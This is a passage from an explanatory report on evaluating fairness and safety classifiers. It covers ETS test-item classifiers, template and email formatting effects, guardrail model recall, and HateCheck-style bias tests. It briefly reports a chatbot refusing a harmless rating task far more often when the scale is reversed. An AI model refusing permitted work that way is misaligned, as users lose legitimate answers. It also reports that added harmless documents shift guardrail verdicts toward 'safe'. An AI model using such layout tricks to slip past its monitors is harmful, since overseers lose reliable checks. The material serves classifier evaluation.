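| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

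The paper highlights Qwen3Guard's rise in recall from 54.9% to 93.8% with hyphens, but recall fell in the other eight combinations of model and template. These tests have no false alarm rate, so a model that flagged nearly everything would score very well. On a smaller set of 195 conversations that included harmless ones, Llama Guard 3 caught 98% of the attacks with every template and wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of the harmless conversations. However, it caught 24% of attacks in another collection, so it is hard to recommend for a collection it hasn't been tested on.

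Training on all three templates at once did not help either. Qwen3Guard then caught only 31% of the attacks written with hyphens. This counts against the view that variety in training makes a classifier robust, though the training set had just 779 conversations and some models' results varied widely between runs.

Dropping one side of the conversation makes some sense when only the user is suspected of bad intentions, but not in a test where either speaker can raise an issue. A program that kept only the woman's turns would delete the answer about the brother's summer, which contains the whole problem. A test maker would have to keep every turn, perhaps as reported speech, and nobody has tested that version.

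### Why short test conversations may be no harder

Most of the conversations in this research are longer or more hostile than those in an English test. In the ETS sample, two colleagues exchange a few sentences about pay rises, which could become a paragraph with small changes. Because the exchange is short, there is little other text to obscure a problem. Nobody spreads a harmful request over several turns to deceive the classifier, and the same GPT models wrote both the conversations and the passages. Leaving conversations out of UniGuard's training made almost no difference to its scores. One interpretation is that the low ETS scores on new formats come mainly from the kinds of issue in those texts, or from the emails.

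This is plausible for emotion issues, which involve alarming words, but less persuasive for KSA issues. The studies cover toxicity, stigma and manipulation, which all concern how people treat each other. None of them measures whether a classifier notices that two speakers share knowledge a test taker may lack, although this mechanism is the most likely to matter in a test and has the least evidence.

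Researchers could separate the possible causes by changing one feature of the same conversations at a time. They could remove the speaker labels, add harmless turns to increase the length, or rewrite the exchange as reported speech. Rewriting needs the most care because a writer who reports the man's answer will be tempted to say that he is busy on the Fourth of July. The speakers left that out, and adding it may make the text fair.

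## What changes when the text is filled into a template

The other seven problematic texts in the ETS out-of-domain set are written requests, which are emails that ETS's software assembles from separate fields. Whether they count as a new format is debatable, because the message inside each email is ordinary prose, much like a short talk. A classifier that ignored the rest of the email would be reading text similar to its training data, but none of the ETS classifiers received the message alone.

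### What each classifier receives

In the template, the library email has 54 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one. The message accounts for 21 of them, the names and subject line for nine, and the field names, colons, brackets and quotation marks for the other 24.

An encoder's output can depend on the template's 24 tokens as well as on the message. Fine-tuning trains an encoder to ignore a bracket or field name only if it appears in both fair and unfair training texts.

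A topic filter assigns the whole string to a single cluster. The message should have the most influence on that choice, but the rest of the string matters more when the message is short. In the ETS sample, the sender's job title, "Airline Customer Support Specialist", appears twice. That could make the filter more likely to put the email in a cluster about air travel, whatever the message is about.

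A large language model has processed a lot of structured data and should recognize an email, but it is more likely to have trouble with isolated fragments. For example, the data-driven prompt forbids well-known people. In a talk, the rest of the sentence usually indicates whether a person is famous, but a field with only a name lacks that context.

### The template in the training data

The emails were only partly new to the ETS classifiers, because one of the four familiar item types also uses a template. Stowe and colleagues had 56 texts in which a caller asks about an event and a schedule follows. In their sample, the schedule is a table that the software has flattened column by column. All the times come first, then all the sessions, and finally the speakers, with an empty entry for the lunch break:

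> … 'Hans Pham', 'Hans Pham', '', 'Olga Gomez'

A reader has to count positions to work out that Olga Gomez is giving the presentation on data protection, which arguably makes this format harder to read than an email. Even the Text Completion sample, which is otherwise plain prose, has an unfilled template placeholder, "ORG_1", where the gym's name should be.

Brackets, quotation marks and bare names were therefore familiar from training. They were also poor predictors of the label, since 18% of the schedule texts have a fairness issue, compared with 19% of the texts in the other three familiar types. The email field names and the use of a whole message inside a field were new.

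The training data still had few examples of an issue inside a template. Only ten of the 56 schedule texts contain an issue, and some of those presumably went into the validation and test sets. Without separate scores for schedules and emails, it is also impossible to tell whether templates caused any of the drop.

### Rewriting the fields as a letter

A test maker can check this directly by turning the fields back into a normal letter and running the classifier again. A short program can do it, because the fields are always the same:

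> Dear library volunteers,
>
> The book sale starts the day after Thanksgiving. Paperbacks cost one dollar, and helpers should arrive at eight.
>
> Maria Ortiz, City Library

If the classifier flags the letter but not the original string, the layout caused the miss. Classifying the message alone is also useful, because if the answer differs from the one for the letter, the names or job titles are the cause, and tidying up the layout won't help.

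The check also needs a control. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested classifiers of AI agents' actions, they included a version of each action with only blank space added at the end. Some models still changed up to 5% of their answers. At that rate, about one answer would change among the 25 ETS emails, so a single changed answer would be weak evidence that the template had an effect.

If the classifier works better on the letter, the test maker can classify letters from then on. This is easier than retraining. It is also less risky than rewriting a conversation, because the message keeps its exact wording.

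### How much layout matters to language models

In the same experiment, the effect depended on the new layout. TS-Guard's false alarm rate rose by 21 percentage points when the actions became typed commands, but by only five when they became lines of Python code. When a language model rewrote the actions as English sentences, no model that accepts free text changed more than about 3% of its answers beyond the control. This was the mildest change, which is encouraging for the letter check, but four of the specialized classifiers accept only structured records and could not process the sentences.

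An unsuitable layout can also make a capable model score poorly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it on the ratings. On one set of ethics questions, five of these models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 with a layout unlike their training data, and between 0.69 and 0.79 with an instruction that matched the task. On long posts about moral dilemmas, they stayed close to chance even with the better layout. A test maker might likewise find that a classifier does better on emotion issues when the text is in letter form but still misses the KSA issues.

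Harmless text around a problem can also hide it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding five harmless Wikipedia documents to a request changed the verdicts of guardrail models in about 14% of cases, usually towards "safe". A few email fields are much shorter than five documents, so the effect on a test email would probably be smaller.

The evidence for other kinds of work is mixed. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports only slight gains in coding performance from putting the same tasks into JSON, Markdown or YAML. In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025), the best layout for questions about tables differed between models, so a test maker who changes models should repeat the check.

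### Templates as a way to test classifiers

Researchers also use "template" in a different sense, to mean a sentence with a slot, such as "I am a [GROUP] person, ask me anything". They fill the slot with different group names and compare the classifier's answers. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the underlying requirement causal fairness, which means that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as religion, should not change the output.

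Suppose a toxicity classifier flags any text that scores above 0.5. It scores a template sentence 0.08 when the slot is filled with "tall" and 0.62 when it is filled with "gay". Neither sentence is toxic and only that word differs, so the word "gay" caused the false positive.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this fault in a real classifier, which gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic, and the classifier learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

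To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into templates and produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|,

where FPR is the false alarm rate on all the sentences, FPR_t is the rate on sentences with the term *t*, and the sum runs over the terms. A classifier that treated every term alike would score zero. Theirs scored 74.13. Since 51 differences of at most 1 can't add up to more than 51, this figure presumably combines the ten copies of the model that they trained. If so, the average gap was about 15 percentage points per term.

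To fix this, they added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to the training data, which lowered the score to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The new passages came from Wikipedia articles rather than comments, so training texts in one format reduced false alarms in another. A test maker whose classifier reacts to certain names could try adding ordinary prose that contains those names, instead of writing more emails.

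### HateCheck and its successors

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *HateCheck*, a broader set of tests for hate speech detectors. They interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research to find likely weaknesses. They then built 29 tests with 3,728 short cases, most of them from templates. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble it. Five people checked the label of every case.

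The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two copies of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products.

| Test sentences | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Neutral, such as "I live with two [GROUP]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [GROUP] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
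| Criticism that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

The two copies of BERT had almost the same macro F1 on held-out tweets from their own collections (70.8 and 70.3), so those scores could not have predicted that one of them would flag four out of five neutral sentences that named a group. SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful sentences, so its excellent scores on harmless ones don't show that it can tell the two apart.

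*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3 had F1 scores of 80 to 89 on the four languages added in 2026. Most models that had no extra training were still weak on negated hate and on criticism that quotes hate.

Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 less formulaic cases. These were more colloquial and about 50% longer, but native speakers who checked a sample found that only 47% to 70% of it, depending on the language, tested what it was supposed to.

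Other researchers have moved further from templates. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large set of real comments that crowd workers had labelled for mentions of identity. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) still swaps identities, but in realistic requests to chatbots. In one, a co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the user when the user was male and an equal 33% when she was female. Staab and colleagues selected questions that tended to produce bias, so examples like this do not show how common it is.

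### The case against template sentences

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, criticize template sentences for being very short, expressing a single idea and usually coming from a handful of patterns. They reworded published templates without changing their meaning, for example from "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" to "[NAME] can be described as a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]". For a toxicity classifier, rewording lowered Dixon and colleagues' measure for false positives by 25% and raised the corresponding measure for false negatives by 127%. For a sentiment classifier, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether it favored one gender.

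Newer models still respond differently when the template changes. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to rate how intelligent the people in different places are. It refused 10% of the time with the original template and 61% of the time with the rating scale reversed, though rewording did not uncover any hidden bias. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) describes direct templates that detected no gender bias in BERT where indirect templates did.

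A large number of test sentences can also make results look more reliable than they are. The 3,822 test items in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) come from only 42 distinct questions. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with each question as one unit, and their main result held. With typing errors added, some language models reported bias that wasn't there much more often than they missed real bias.

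### The case for them

The main argument for templates is that they isolate one cause. If two sentences differ only in a group name, any difference in their scores must come from that name. In natural text, group names come with particular topics and styles, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier reacted to the name, the topic or the style. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses both artificial pairs and natural queries, treats neither as decisive alone, and relies on the two agreeing.

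In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested how closely results from templates match results from real texts. They swapped the names of politicians, companies and other entities in about 1,000 varied templates per task and in real texts, then compared which names each model favored. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.88 and 0.98. This is strong evidence that templates can show which names a model favors in real texts, although a language model had first rewritten some of the real texts to remove clues to the original name.

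The number of templates probably explains much of the disagreement with Seshadri and colleagues, who used one to seven starting templates per task. A high correlation is also weak evidence about the size of a bias. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), rewriting template sentences in more natural language did not change the overall conclusion but roughly halved the measured effect.

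### What a template score predicts

A good score on template sentences predicts little about performance on natural text. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing one of their HateCheck tests shows only that a model lacks the weakness being tested. A model can also do well because its training data resembles the test. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes a detector that correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones, but the paper warns that some of the detector's training examples exploited the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

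*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared HateCheck with real use by having people label 240,000 random tweets from a single day. The detectors' average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets.

Much of that gap comes from the base rate. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, compared with 0.7% of the tweets, and random guessing would have an average precision close to those figures. Relative to guessing, the detectors did better on the tweets, but they were not good enough to use unsupervised, because even the best detector for each language or country never had precision and recall above 50% at the same time. HateCheck was also an unreliable guide to choosing a detector. In English, the best open-source classifier came last of four on HateCheck but a close second on the tweets.

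A bad score is more informative than a good one because it can identify an error that also occurs in practice. HateCheck showed that detectors confuse quoting hate with expressing it. Tonneau and colleagues examined harmless tweets that detectors had rated as highly hateful and found that many mentioned or quoted someone else's hate speech.

For test fairness, a useful template would put the possible issue in the slot. For example, "The sale starts the day after [EVENT]" could be filled with Thanksgiving, Diwali or the staff meeting, and the classifier should flag the two holidays but not the staff meeting. The test maker could put the same sentence into a talk, a conversation and an email, as an easy first step towards the matched test described earlier. If the classifier flags Thanksgiving in the talk but misses it in the email, the test maker has found a specific fault to fix. Even if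 it flags both holidays in all three formats, it may still miss other kinds of issue, such as the regional word "hoagie".
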